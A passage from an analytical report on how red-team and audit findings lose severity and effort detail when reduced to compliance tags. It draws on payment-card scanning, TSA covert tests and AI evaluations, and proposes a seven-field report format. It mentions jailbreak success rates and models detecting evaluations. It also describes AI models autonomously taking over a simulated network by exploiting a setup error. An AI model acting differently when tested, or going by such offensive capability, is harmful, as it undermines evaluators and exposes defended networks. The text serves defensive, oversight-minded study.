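| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 | 4 |

All six vendors certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. Their scanners each sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests, but none detected that the shop sent sensitive information over an unencrypted connection, or found either of two flaws that let an attacker send commands to the database through a login page. The best scanner also reported a database flaw that didn't exist, and the researchers had to change their code to get the certificate.

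Scanners had detected about a quarter of the remaining flaws (21 of 85), but the vendors did not require the shop to fix them. Some of these waivers were legitimate, because the rules make only 26 of the 29 flaws mandatory to fix, but others were not. Every scanner detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the council's guidelines treat as an automatic failure. Only two vendors failed the shop for it. The other four reported the flaw as low-severity or informational and did not require a fix. A bank that received only the certificate would not know that the scanner had found the exposed database.

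Decoupling may explain the waivers, but the scanner missed most of the remaining flaws, which is a limit of the test. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that commercial incentives also matter, because a strict vendor might lose customers to a lenient one. Their results neither confirm nor rule this out. Price was a poor guide to strictness, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than one vendor's $2,995 system.

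Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 gentler tests on 1,203 live shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common mandatory flaw, on 63% of the sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts from other websites, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with a script. About 5% exposed a database port, but none accepted the default database password. The researchers did not check the sites' certificates, but inferred from banks' requirement for a scan that most had passed one.

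The questionnaire is meant to cover what a scanner cannot detect, but it relies heavily on trusting merchants' answers. In the most comprehensive version, 271 of 340 questions concern company policies or what the application can do, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the remaining 69. Power describes a similar situation, except that for most merchants nobody independently audits even the system of checks.

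When the researchers shared their results, the council said it approves vendors by having them scan a test site, which it keeps changing so that vendors cannot learn the answers. It also warns or removes vendors after customers complain. Six scanners are too few to represent a whole industry, and the results are several years old.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

A standard could also fail because its text is inadequate, even if everyone follows it. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, examined this possibility by assuming perfect compliance. Six researchers divided up three US standards and read them line by line. For each control, they asked what could go wrong in an organisation that did exactly what the text required. They kept only the 148 problems on which all the readers of a standard agreed. Four outside experts then judged 49 of them.

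| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax agency rules on protecting tax data (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| System security on the electric grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

"Confirmed" means that an expert had seen the problem in practice, and "plausible" that it could occur elsewhere. Experts confirmed 36 of the 49 problems overall, but the rate differed widely between standards. The expert on the electric grid, who had helped write its standards, confirmed only one problem in nine and explained that other standards in the same series cover some of the gaps. The overall rate probably does not hold for all 148 problems, because each standard had only one or two experts and the sample was weighted towards the most serious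 problems.

PCI DSS requires companies to fix the weaknesses found in a penetration test, an authorised attack on their systems. But the version that Stevens and colleagues read does not set a deadline or name anyone responsible. An assessor told them that companies often put off the repairs, then have one or two people work on them full time for 30 to 40 days before the inspection. Decoupling predicts this pattern. A company can have a clean record on the day of the audit even if the weaknesses were open for most of the period before it.

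Some rules discourage good practice. Two PCI DSS items add checks only if a company already has certain safeguards, such as automated monitoring, so a company without the safeguard complies automatically. The electric grid's regulator can fine companies for violations they discover and report themselves. The grid expert believed this discourages companies from looking for weaknesses or sharing what they find. An AI developer that faced penalties for every recorded finding would have a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

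NIST told the researchers that compliance programmes were never intended as audit checklists, but all four experts had themselves seen auditors use them that way. This is hard to avoid when fines are large, because a company that could be fined wants to know exactly what the auditor will check.

The experts' objections also show why reading a standard is a poor way to measure an organisation's security. Two officials from New York City's cybersecurity agency rejected a concern about unprotected names in tax records because their agency always encrypts the whole record, which the standard does not require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) later studied organisations that add their own security measures to fill gaps they see in compliance programmes. Some organisations may therefore be more secure than a weak control requires, but an outsider who sees only the compliance record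 cannot tell which ones.

Fixing the standards was difficult. The payment-card council accepted one suggestion and extended the next version of its standard to cover a company's whole network instead of only the part that holds card data. The tax agency sent only automatic replies to the researchers' nine attempts to contact it over three months. Organisations that catalogue software flaws turned the researchers away because a compliance document is not software.

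### Military red teams

The US Defense Department has its own red teams attack its networks, so the findings come from people who adapt to the target. In 2013, its Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) reported problems with how these teams worked and how the department handled their results. DoD OIG's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) examined whether the red teams and the organisations they attacked had corrected those problems.

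The recommendations suggest that some had not. The inspector general told US Southern Command to rank the risk of each unrepaired weakness in its red-team reports, to act immediately on the most serious, and to enter any it could not fix immediately in a plan of action and milestones, a list of open weaknesses with tasks and dates. The attacks had evidently found weaknesses, but seven years after the original report the command still needed to be told to rank and repair them. DoD OIG's entry on the federal oversight website lists that recommendation and three others as open.

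The plan of action is sensible, since a command may need months to replace an old system and someone has to track the work. But it can also lead to Power's problem. An auditor can easily verify that a weakness is on the list, that an officer has approved the list and that every entry has a date. To find out whether an attacker could still exploit the weakness, somebody has to attack again.

Other cybersecurity problems were also slow to be fixed. DoD OIG reported that the department had closed 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations covered by a summary report, leaving 459 open in August 2020, some of them from 2011. However, these recommendations concern documents and procedures as well as exploitable flaws, and an open recommendation may be nearly complete. A written record and an oversight body did not guarantee prompt action, but the figures don't establish that the department would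 have acted faster without them.

### Airport checkpoints

At US airports, undercover testers try to carry guns and simulated bombs past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners. *Aviation Security* (2019), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), followed the results of these tests from the checkpoint to TSA's leadership. The auditors watched 26 tests at five airports and analysed data from more than 15,000.

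Local airport staff ran many of the tests, and a headquarters team repeated some of them to check the results. At checkpoints, the headquarters team consistently recorded lower detection rates than local staff did, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for reliable data. The rates are classified, so the public report gives only the direction of the gap. One likely cause is that screeners could tell when a test was under way. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told GAO that the testers always used the same bag.

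TSA nevertheless reported the higher, less reliable local figures to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance. Officials there saw the detection rate but not the conditions that inflated it. The rate was wrong before anyone summarised it, unlike a certificate that hides an open database.

TSA also lost information about risk when it chose which tests to run. Its 2016 risk assessment included 20 attack scenarios that used the expedited lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of the 30 scenarios that airports and headquarters tested in 2017 involved such a lane. The managers who chose the scenarios relied mainly on their own judgement about which procedures screeners tended to get wrong. That approach is reasonable for finding common mistakes, but it doesn't reliably test whether screeners would stop the attacks that most worried TSA's analysts.

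After a failed test, the tester had to choose one of three causes: the screener did not know the procedure, performed it badly, or did not consider it important. The headquarters testers GAO observed said they picked one of these by default once they had ruled out the other two. Their records therefore had a cause for every failure, but not necessarily the right one. A red-team platform that assigns the same compliance tags to every finding likewise produces a complete record whose tags may not be right.

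A separate TSA office ran more rigorous tests and submitted the systemic weaknesses it found to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018 it had submitted nine weaknesses, three of which concerned checkpoint or baggage screening. TSA had closed one after two years by changing a policy. The other eight had been open for four months to two and a half years, and three of them had waited at least four months for TSA to decide which office was responsible. GAO had warned in 2008 that TSA had no systematic way to ensure that it considered recommendations from covert tests.

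But the tests did lead to some improvements. In 2016, TSA analysed failures across airports and found that screeners struggled to interpret X-ray images of certain objects. It tried out new procedures, including having passengers take larger electronics out of their bags, and introduced them nationwide after detection improved in the trial. TSA fixed a class of failure instead of retraining the individual screeners who had failed. It could do this because the records were detailed enough for analysts to find the pattern.

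GAO made nine recommendations and later closed all of them as implemented. Its published follow-up gives good evidence that some were. TSA concluded that its old results were unreliable for national analysis, and in March 2020 it introduced a replacement programme with specially trained testers, standard test items and a sample of airports designed to represent the country. For the repair process, however, GAO relied on a revised charter that requires an owner and a plan within 60 days, and regular progress reviews. This met GAO's recommendations, but the follow-up does not show whether TSA fixed the eight open weaknesses. That closely fits Power's account, although secrecy may partly explain the omission.

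In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported a more recent dispute, this one over secrecy. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, had sent red teams through airport checkpoints as part of an audit. The department let only 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, see a key finding. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November 2025 and was still waiting for a formal response four months later, although the secretary at the time had testified that the department had implemented every recommendation.

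CBS News based this account largely on the inspector general's letters, and the department may have taken steps it did not report to the auditors. But if the account is right, the finding kept all its detail but did not reach the people who could act on it. This could happen with AI too, especially with findings about weapons, because the most severe findings are often the most dangerous to circulate.

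### Cyber Essentials

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is the best evidence that a checklist can work. The government launched it in 2014 to protect organisations against common internet attacks. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. An assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire for the basic certificate, and also tests its systems for Cyber Essentials Plus.

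According to the UK government, organisations with the scheme's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Claims are a better measure than audit results because they follow from actual losses. However, organisations choose whether to seek certification, and those that do may already be more careful. The 92% figure does not separate this selection effect from the effect of the controls.

Certified organisations make 8% as many claims as others. Selection explains the whole difference only if they would have made that few without the controls. If they would have made half as many claims as others, the controls reduced their claims by 84%, and if they would have made a fifth as many, by 60%. Carefulness alone seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, but certified firms may also be smaller or in safer industries, which could add to it. Some small firms also receive limited insurance with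 their certificate and may never think to use it, which could lower the claim rate if the comparison includes those policies.

Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the selection problem by comparing the same networks with and without the controls. They considered 200 known vulnerabilities in the kind of networks small businesses use, and judged that the controls would fully or partly prevent attacks on the great majority. They assumed that businesses had set up the controls properly and that attackers relied on widely available tools. Most users in the government's own 2024 evaluation also believed that the scheme protected them, but their opinions are weaker evidence. The evidence suggests that the controls probably prevent many common attacks, though the effect is smaller than the headline figure.

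Cyber Essentials may do better than some other schemes because it has few controls and they concern the systems themselves. For example, it requires organisations to install important security updates within 14 days, whereas the PCI DSS text that Stevens and colleagues examined set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a penetration test. An organisation can still answer the questionnaire falsely, but if it truthfully says that it installs these updates on time, its computers are harder to attack, which merely having a policy on updates would not ensure.

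### What carries over to AI systems

The organisational problems should be much the same in AI, because they do not depend on the technology. An AI developer may also pay the firm that tests it, let its own staff run the tests, or leave no one responsible for a finding. A company that relies on its own red team could do what TSA did and have outsiders repeat some of the tests. If both teams had similar skill, time and access, a large difference between their results would cast doubt on the internal figures.

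Screeners who recognise the test bag resemble models that detect an evaluation, but the problem is harder to fix in AI. TSA can recruit unfamiliar testers and buy new bags, while a developer has to make an entire conversation or working environment look real. The direction of the error is also harder to predict, because a screener who expects a test will probably be more alert, but a model may do better or worse.

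Retesting is more difficult as well. If a shop leaves its database open to the internet, almost any competent scan will find it, and one more scan can confirm the repair. An AI system's behaviour varies between runs. Suppose the bank's repair reduces the success rate of the known attack from 70% to 10%. One retest would then miss the remaining weakness 90% of the time, and ten retests would all miss it with probability

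0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The bank would need 29 independent retests to bring that probability below 5%. If a control requires only that the company retest the weakness, one retest would satisfy it as well as 29.

AI systems can also change without any action by the company that uses them. A payment-card scan is out of date after a quarter at most, but the shop controls most of its own software between scans. The bank's assistant depends on a model that its supplier may update or replace at any time. The new version may resist the attack that worked before and be vulnerable to one that used to fail. A certificate or test result that does not name the model version may therefore describe a system that no longer exists.

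Language models also differ from ordinary software in how their flaws can be repaired. Most flaws in the test shop had known remedies, such as a new setting or a software update, and Cyber Essentials works largely by getting organisations to apply them. No equivalent update removes every jailbreak from a language model. But much of an AI system is ordinary software, and a checklist could reasonably require access controls such as the bank's rule on customer accounts.

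The insurance evidence for Cyber Essentials concerns frequent attacks on many fairly similar organisations. Insurers could eventually collect comparable data on leaked addresses or hijacked AI agents, but not on a catastrophe that has never happened. A scheme could therefore greatly reduce ordinary claims without anyone knowing whether it had made the catastrophe less likely.

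## What should a report record to preserve severity and adaptivity?

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six AI red-teaming exercises and 104 research papers and found no standard procedure for disclosing results. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those came with its full set of 38,961 attacks. None of the organisers published the complete cost.

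All six exercises found risky or harmful behaviour, but none stopped a release. The developers adopted or proposed repairs instead, and often described them in so little detail that Feffer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the repairs had dealt with the risks. The review relied on public documents, so the companies may have kept better records internally.

The exercises also differed greatly in effort, though a compliance file could describe any of the systems tested as "red-teamed". Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and some kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get. Two other exercises lasted six or seven months before release.

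Feffer and colleagues proposed a bank of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions include whether the testers' resources match those of a real attacker, how much risk is acceptable, who is in charge of repairs and how the organisers will judge whether the repairs work. They also want reports to name any significant risks that the testers knowingly left untested.

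Reporting has improved unevenly since then. Some developers now publish attackers' success rates by number of attempts, and a test led OpenAI to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Researchers and regulators have also produced formats that record much more than a compliance tag. But AI red-team reports still have no common standard.

### The planned ISO/IEC specifications

Two ISO/IEC technical specifications in preparation may help. TS 42119-7 covers red teaming, and TS 42119-8 covers assessing the quality, including the safety, of generative systems that answer text prompts with text. ISO uses technical specifications for subjects that aren't ready for a full international standard.

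ISO/IEC registered the red-teaming project on 15 April 2025. The document will give guidance on terminology, choosing risks and objectives, and planning and carrying out tests of any kind of AI system.

Part 8 may matter more for reports, because its scope includes the interpretation of results and good documentation practice. It is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance. Singapore proposed the project, according to SmartCitiesWorld, and ISO/IEC lists it as an approved work item with a working-group draft. Neither part appears to have been published by early December 2026. The only relevant part that is finished is Part 2, a general overview of AI testing that ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025.

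### Five existing formats

Organisations that don't want to wait can borrow from formats that already exist:

- An AI flaw report is a form that an outside researcher or user sends to a developer or a coordinating body. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, present an open-source version, which builds on a proposal that Longpre and others made in 2025.
- STREAM is a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote the first version for benchmarks on chemical and biological misuse, after consulting 23 experts.
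- Attack potential is a score that evaluators under the Common Criteria give to the effort an attack requires.
- A threat-led penetration test is an attack on the live systems of a bank or other financial firm, based on the methods of real attackers. EU Delegated Regulation 2025/1190 lists what the resulting reports must contain.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Nuclear operators and railways have long used them.

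| Format | Severity | Adaptivity | Who receives the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flaw report | Preserved: the type of harm, who is affected and whether harm has already occurred | Mostly lost: how to repeat the attack, but little about the search for it | Developers, coordinating bodies and incident databases |
| STREAM | Partly preserved: the threat, and the results that would indicate a dangerous capability | Partly preserved: safeguards, number of runs and methods of drawing out the model's abilities | Anyone who reads the developer's model report |
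| Attack potential | Lost | Preserved: time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment | The certification body, while customers usually see only the level of assurance |
| Threat-led penetration test reports | Preserved: the business functions at stake and the risk of leaving a weakness open | Preserved: successful and failed lines of attack, and any help the testers received | The firm and its financial supervisor |
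| Safety case | Preserved if the argument starts from the worst harm | Preserved if the evidence includes attackers who adapt | Whoever decides whether the system may operate |

### How the formats handle consequences

The FLARE-AI form opens with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions the reporter sees next. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and the academics among them wanted severity assessments to separate harm to individuals from harm to society. The bank's finding needs both assessments, because one leaked address could endanger one person, and the same flaw used on every account would affect all the customers.

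STREAM addresses severity through thresholds. Under STREAM, a developer should explain which threat a test is relevant to and which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The developer should also state the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong and disclose whether it registered them in advance. A threshold published before the test makes a bad score harder to explain away. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a developer could follow it fully and still report on a poor test.

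Attack potential does not account for the consequences of an attack. A smart card that protects a canteen account would get the same score as one that protects a national identity register if both took equal effort to break. Evaluators under the Common Criteria can leave consequences out because the customer is supposed to know what the product will protect, but a chatbot's developer often doesn't know this.

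In the EU's financial-sector tests, testers consider severity from the start by targeting systems that support critical or important business functions. The firm must then write a remediation plan that gives the cause of each weakness, who will repair it and the risk of leaving it open. A register that records only a "medium" rating omits all these details.

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the assistant will not disclose one customer's data to another". The writers break it into smaller claims, attach evidence to each, and, in good practice, record any remaining doubts. If the first claim covers only everyday errors, an otherwise careful argument can omit catastrophes.

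### How the formats handle effort

Attack potential is the most exact measure of an attacker's effort. In the general Common Criteria method, evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points. An attack that takes up to a week gets 1 point for time, while one that takes up to three months gets 10. Needing a proficient attacker adds 3 points, needing an expert adds 6, and needing specialised equipment adds 4. A total below 10 falls in the lowest band, and a product that such an attack defeats does not count as resistant even to attackers with basic ability and resources.

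The bank's tester took two days (1 point), was proficient or expert (3 or 6), needed no more than easy access (0 or 1), and used only public knowledge and ordinary equipment (0). The total is between 4 and 8, so by this measure the bank's assistant would fail the easiest evaluation.

The sum loses information, as other scores do. Three months of work by an amateur with ordinary equipment and one day's work by an expert with specialised equipment both score 10, but monitoring is much more likely to catch the amateur. The five separate factors are therefore worth recording alongside the total. Smart card evaluators also score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. Doing the same would have made AISI's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours easier to interpret, because the 10 minutes excluded discovery.

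The EU's test reports record more of what happened. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks and then describe the lines of attack that failed as well as those that succeeded. Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as access to an inner system they couldn't reach alone, so that the test can continue. They have to record this help, because otherwise a reader would think they had broken through every layer by themselves.

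The fields in STREAM include the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the methods testers used to get the model to show its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish benchmarks from red teaming, but these fields would suit reports on either. Flaw reports often omit even the version. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name, or leave other details to an open text field. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the location and the way the user reached the model.

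A safety case can use measurements of effort directly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose red team estimates how much effort it takes to get around the safeguards. The developer uses the estimate to model how many people would give up before causing harm. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about those people, but the safety case is the only format in the table that explicitly connects adaptivity to severity.

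### Who can act on the record

Findings from the EU's financial tests go most directly to someone who can insist on a repair. The supervisor receives the remediation plan and a summary of the findings, and later issues an attestation that the firm carried out the test as required. Other authorities can rely on this attestation instead of ordering their own test. The attestation is much closer to a compliance tag than the reports are, so an outsider who sees only the attestation learns little about the firm's weaknesses.

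FLARE-AI can send one machine-readable report to many developers, agencies and databases, which helps when the same flaw affects several models. Longpre and colleagues don't present it as a compliance tool, and it doesn't prepare submissions for particular regulators. A STREAM report is public, but a customer has to find and understand it. Two of its fields would be especially useful to a company's board: how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment, and whether anyone disagreed about them.

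### One result in two formats

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest cyber range so far. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), AISI wanted to test whether models could find their own way into a well-designed network with no deliberately planted weakness.

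A compliance tag might record the result as "MEASURE 2.7: offensive cyber evaluation completed, December 2026". A more detailed entry would add "success rate 100%".

The full record below covers GPT-6.2 Astra. Details of the target and its limits come mainly from *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), and the number of runs, test dates and fastest time from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

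| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | A pre-release version, with its cyber safeguards off, tested from 10 to 13 November |
| Target | The simulated network of a company that does sensitive research, with many recommended protections but no cloud services or real users |
| Goal | Administrative control of the research systems |
| Defenders | Automated protection on the machines, but no people or AI systems responding to an intrusion |
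| Extra access | A setup error let the model reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines |
| Result | Success in all 12 runs |
| Effort | Median of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) and $168 |
| Fastest run | 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50 |
| Not tested | The model with safeguards on, a defended network, or the help the model could give a human attacker |

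Twelve successes in 12 runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the lowest success rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 78%

Even at that rate, an attacker paying $168 per run would spend only about $215 per success. The limit applies only to this network with this setup error.

The record also gives a rough curve of success by effort. After about $50 of spending, one run in 12 had succeeded, and after $168, half had. GPT-6 Astra, the older model, needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours, so the newer model cut the cost by about 60%. This difference would not appear in a report that gave only the success rate, which was 100% for both models.

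Several decisions depend on which version a reader sees.

| Decision | With the tag alone | With the full record |
|---|---|---|
| How much should OpenAI invest in safeguards? | No reason to change, because the evaluation is complete | A great deal, because the model is highly capable without them, and someone who stole it could run it without them |
| What should a company with a similar network improve first? | No guidance | Its ability to notice and stop an intruder within hours, which the range lacked |
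| Should the company replace its outer defences? | A 100% success rate suggests that it should | The test is weak evidence either way, because the setup error let the model bypass that layer |
| What should AISI test next? | Nothing, because the item is closed | The same network with the error corrected and active defenders added |

The effort figures also matter to the company, because an attacker who started on a Friday evening and took the median time would finish on Saturday. If the company's security staff worked only on weekdays, they would not find out until Monday. Constantin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which reviewed the network's design, told organisations to act now.

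This test deliberately excluded the safeguards, so OpenAI's decision also needs evidence about them. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra's figure is a rate per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed for between 8.5% and 59% of requests. Recording both this test's result and the refusal rate would give readers a better idea of the risk than either does alone.

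OpenAI uses the rating "Critical" for, among other things, a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI considers that its results support this rating for both models, a conclusion no one could draw from a bare tag.

A record of effort goes out of date as attackers get better tools. Under the Common Criteria, an attack that takes less than a day gets no points for time, and an operator who only supplies a goal needs little expertise. A year or two earlier, the same attack would probably have taken several experts. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's ranges, a small and weakly defended network. AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts. Every entry on effort therefore needs a date and a description of the tools.

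### A minimal record

Seven fields would preserve most of what these formats together contain. The selection is a new synthesis, not a published standard, and nobody has tested it in practice.

| Field | What to write | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible consequence and its reversibility | The most serious harm that could plausibly follow, and whether anyone could undo it | An attacker collects every customer's address, including those of people in hiding, and nobody can take the addresses back |
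| Conditions | Version, safeguards, access, defenders and any help given | Current version, normal safeguards, a customer's login and no inside knowledge |
| Success by effort | Results at several levels of attempts, time or money | No success in 40 conversations, success in the 41st, then seven successes in ten repeats |
| Search budget | The total effort, who made it and why they stopped | One experienced tester, 51 conversations over two days |
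| Class of failure | The underlying weakness, not the wording of one attack | The assistant can retrieve accounts other than the logged-in customer's |
| Retest by an adaptive tester | The new effort spent trying to get around the repair | None yet, only ten repeats of the old attack |
| What was not tested | Plausible failures that nobody looked for | Payment records |

The consequence field omits likelihood because a red team can rarely estimate it. "Credible" means that a knowledgeable person can describe how the observed failure could lead to the harm, given what the system can reach. Hypothetical failure B would therefore be recorded as a $1 billion loss even if nobody knew whether it happened once in a million sessions or once in a billion. A risk team can add a likelihood range later without overwriting the consequence.

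When an attack works, the search budget overlaps with the record of how success varied with effort. When testers find no successful attack, the report has only the budget, which is more informative if the report also records why they stopped. A clean result is stronger evidence of safety when an expert stopped for lack of ideas rather than lack of time.

A report should include partial progress under success by effort when the testers can measure it. A table of only full successes would not distinguish a model that nearly finished from one that failed at the first step. In its April range, AISI counted how many of 32 steps each model completed and plotted this against the number of tokens used. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

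The class of failure is usually the hardest field to complete. A tester sees that certain words made the assistant reveal an address, but an engineer may be the only one who knows that the assistant can access every account. The two should fill it in together. If they don't know the cause, they should write "unknown", because a guess could lead the bank to fix the wrong thing.

An organisation can record all this and still use compliance tags and severity scores. A tag is a good index if it links to the record. Executives don't need to read all seven fields. For the bank's board, one sentence hardly longer than a typical row in a risk register would be enough: "In two days, one tester learned to get other customers' addresses from the assistant, and nobody has yet tried to get around our repair."

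### Hazardous detail and tiered disclosure

A full record may help attackers. The method is usually the most dangerous part, and the minimal record leaves it in the transcript. But the other fields can also help attackers. A criminal who learns that one product withstood a week of attacks and another failed in ten minutes knows which to attack, and the class of failure may suggest how.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a developer omit sensitive details from its public report and give them to an independent third party, such as an AI security institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. This works only if readers trust the third party and its statement is specific. For example, "our own testers needed six hours to break the repaired version" would record the effort required without revealing the method, but "we reviewed the evaluation" would be nearly as uninformative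 as a tag.

An organisation could set up three tiers.

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| Customers and the public | The consequence in general terms, the conditions, the search budget, what was not tested and the third party's statement |
| Executives, auditors and regulators | All seven fields |
| Engineers and adaptive retesters | All seven fields, the transcripts and the details of the repair |

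Each restricted tier needs at least one named person with authority to order a repair or stop the system. Otherwise secrecy can keep a finding from the people who could act on it, as in the dispute over airport checkpoints. Feffer and colleagues also want organisers to justify any detail they withhold or delay, which makes it harder to keep something secret merely because it is embarrassing.

Some evidence should not be in the record. In many countries, possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime even for someone who only wants to report it. FLARE-AI therefore stops such reports early and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Longpre and colleagues also warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so their system doesn't keep the reports that pass through it. A company that keeps its own full records must protect them as carefully as the systems they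 describe.

### Legal exposure

Company lawyers may object to "worst credible consequence" more than to any other field, because if the harm later occurs, the record shows that the company foresaw it. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was legally privileged.

This worry already affects what companies write down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who respond to breaches and found that lawyers often discourage written reports or keep recommendations out of them. A detailed format could make this worse if it led companies to test less or to share results only by telephone.

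A company that keeps vague records can still face legal liability, because testing a dangerous system and writing down almost nothing may look negligent. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to leave findings out. Under a confidential reporting system that US aviation has had since 1976, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty, though the protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI might protect companies that record a serious finding, but only if they also fix it.

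Outside testers need legal protection. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential to have safe harbours, which shield researchers who act in good faith from legal action. Without a safe harbour, a researcher has a reason to leave out the details of access and effort that a developer needs.

### Cost

Longpre and colleagues found that existing flaw reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields. More detail speeds up the recipient's work but discourages people from reporting. Their compromise is six required fields and a longer path with up to 30.

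Writing a separate record for every finding would be impractical for automated testing. The Llama Scout test produced 573 findings in about three hours. At two hours per record, documenting them all would take 1,146 hours. Many of those findings probably share a cause, so a report could have one record per class of failure and leave the individual attempts in the exported file. If there were 20 classes, the records would take 40 hours.

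An organisation can save more by keeping the full record only for failures with serious consequences. It should not also exclude failures that seem unlikely, because the record is meant to preserve information about rare catastrophes. The adaptive retest will often be the greatest expense, because it takes a skilled person's time. A few automated repeats may be enough for the offensive job advertisement in the Llama Scout test.

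### Gaming and comparability

A company that wants a reassuring record can get one by hiring weak testers, giving them little time, or describing the worst consequence mildly. Recording the search budget shows how much time the testers had. Weak testers are harder to detect, but a team can provide evidence of its skill by measuring its success rate against systems known to be unsafe. Someone outside the product team could describe the worst consequence, preferably before the test, when nobody yet knows which answer would suit the company.

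A detailed format does not guarantee serious work. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished only the year before. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people responsible assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The untested-areas field might be especially vulnerable to this, because "none" is easy to write. An auditor could reasonably reject that answer, since no red team tests everything.

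A more serious difficulty is that a buyer can compare five success rates in a column, but not five descriptions of effort by different testers. Testers could partly solve this by agreeing to report results at fixed points, such as the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts or after $100 and $1,000 of computing. The three OpenAI models that AISI tested are comparable because they attacked the same network with the same goal. A company can also run a fixed benchmark alongside its adaptive tests and report both.

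Even then, the seven fields won't yield one ranking. If one product fails quickly with mild consequences and another fails disastrously but only after months, the buyer has to decide which matters more. With a single score, that decision would depend on weights the buyer may never have seen. The conditions and budget also show when two success rates should not be compared, so the record may lead to fewer but better comparisons.

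### Testing whether the format matters

No published study appears to have compared how different report formats affect readers' decisions. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions of their form to report real flaws, which revealed ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. They leave the form's effects on reporting rates and recipients' work to future research. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' spring 2025 reports against STREAM. This measures how much the developers disclosed, but not whether a different report would have changed a reader's decision.

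A fairly cheap experiment could test this. Researchers would build several AI assistants with known flaws, much as Rahaman and colleagues built a shop to test payment-card scanners. A red team would attack the assistants, and the researchers would write up each finding as a compliance tag, as a severity level with a success rate, and as a minimal record. They would then randomly assign risk managers and auditors to one format and ask them whether to release each assistant, what to repair first and whether to order more tests.

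Because the researchers planted the flaws, they would know which decisions were sound. They should include some findings that look alarming but could do little harm. Otherwise the most frightening format would appear to be the best, since its readers would block every release. The researchers should also measure how long each decision took and how often readers of the same format agreed.

To detect a rise in sound decisions from 40% to 60% with 80% power, each format would need about

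(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94 readers

if each reader judged one finding. Three formats would take roughly 280 people. Several findings per reader would reduce that number, though not in proportion, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

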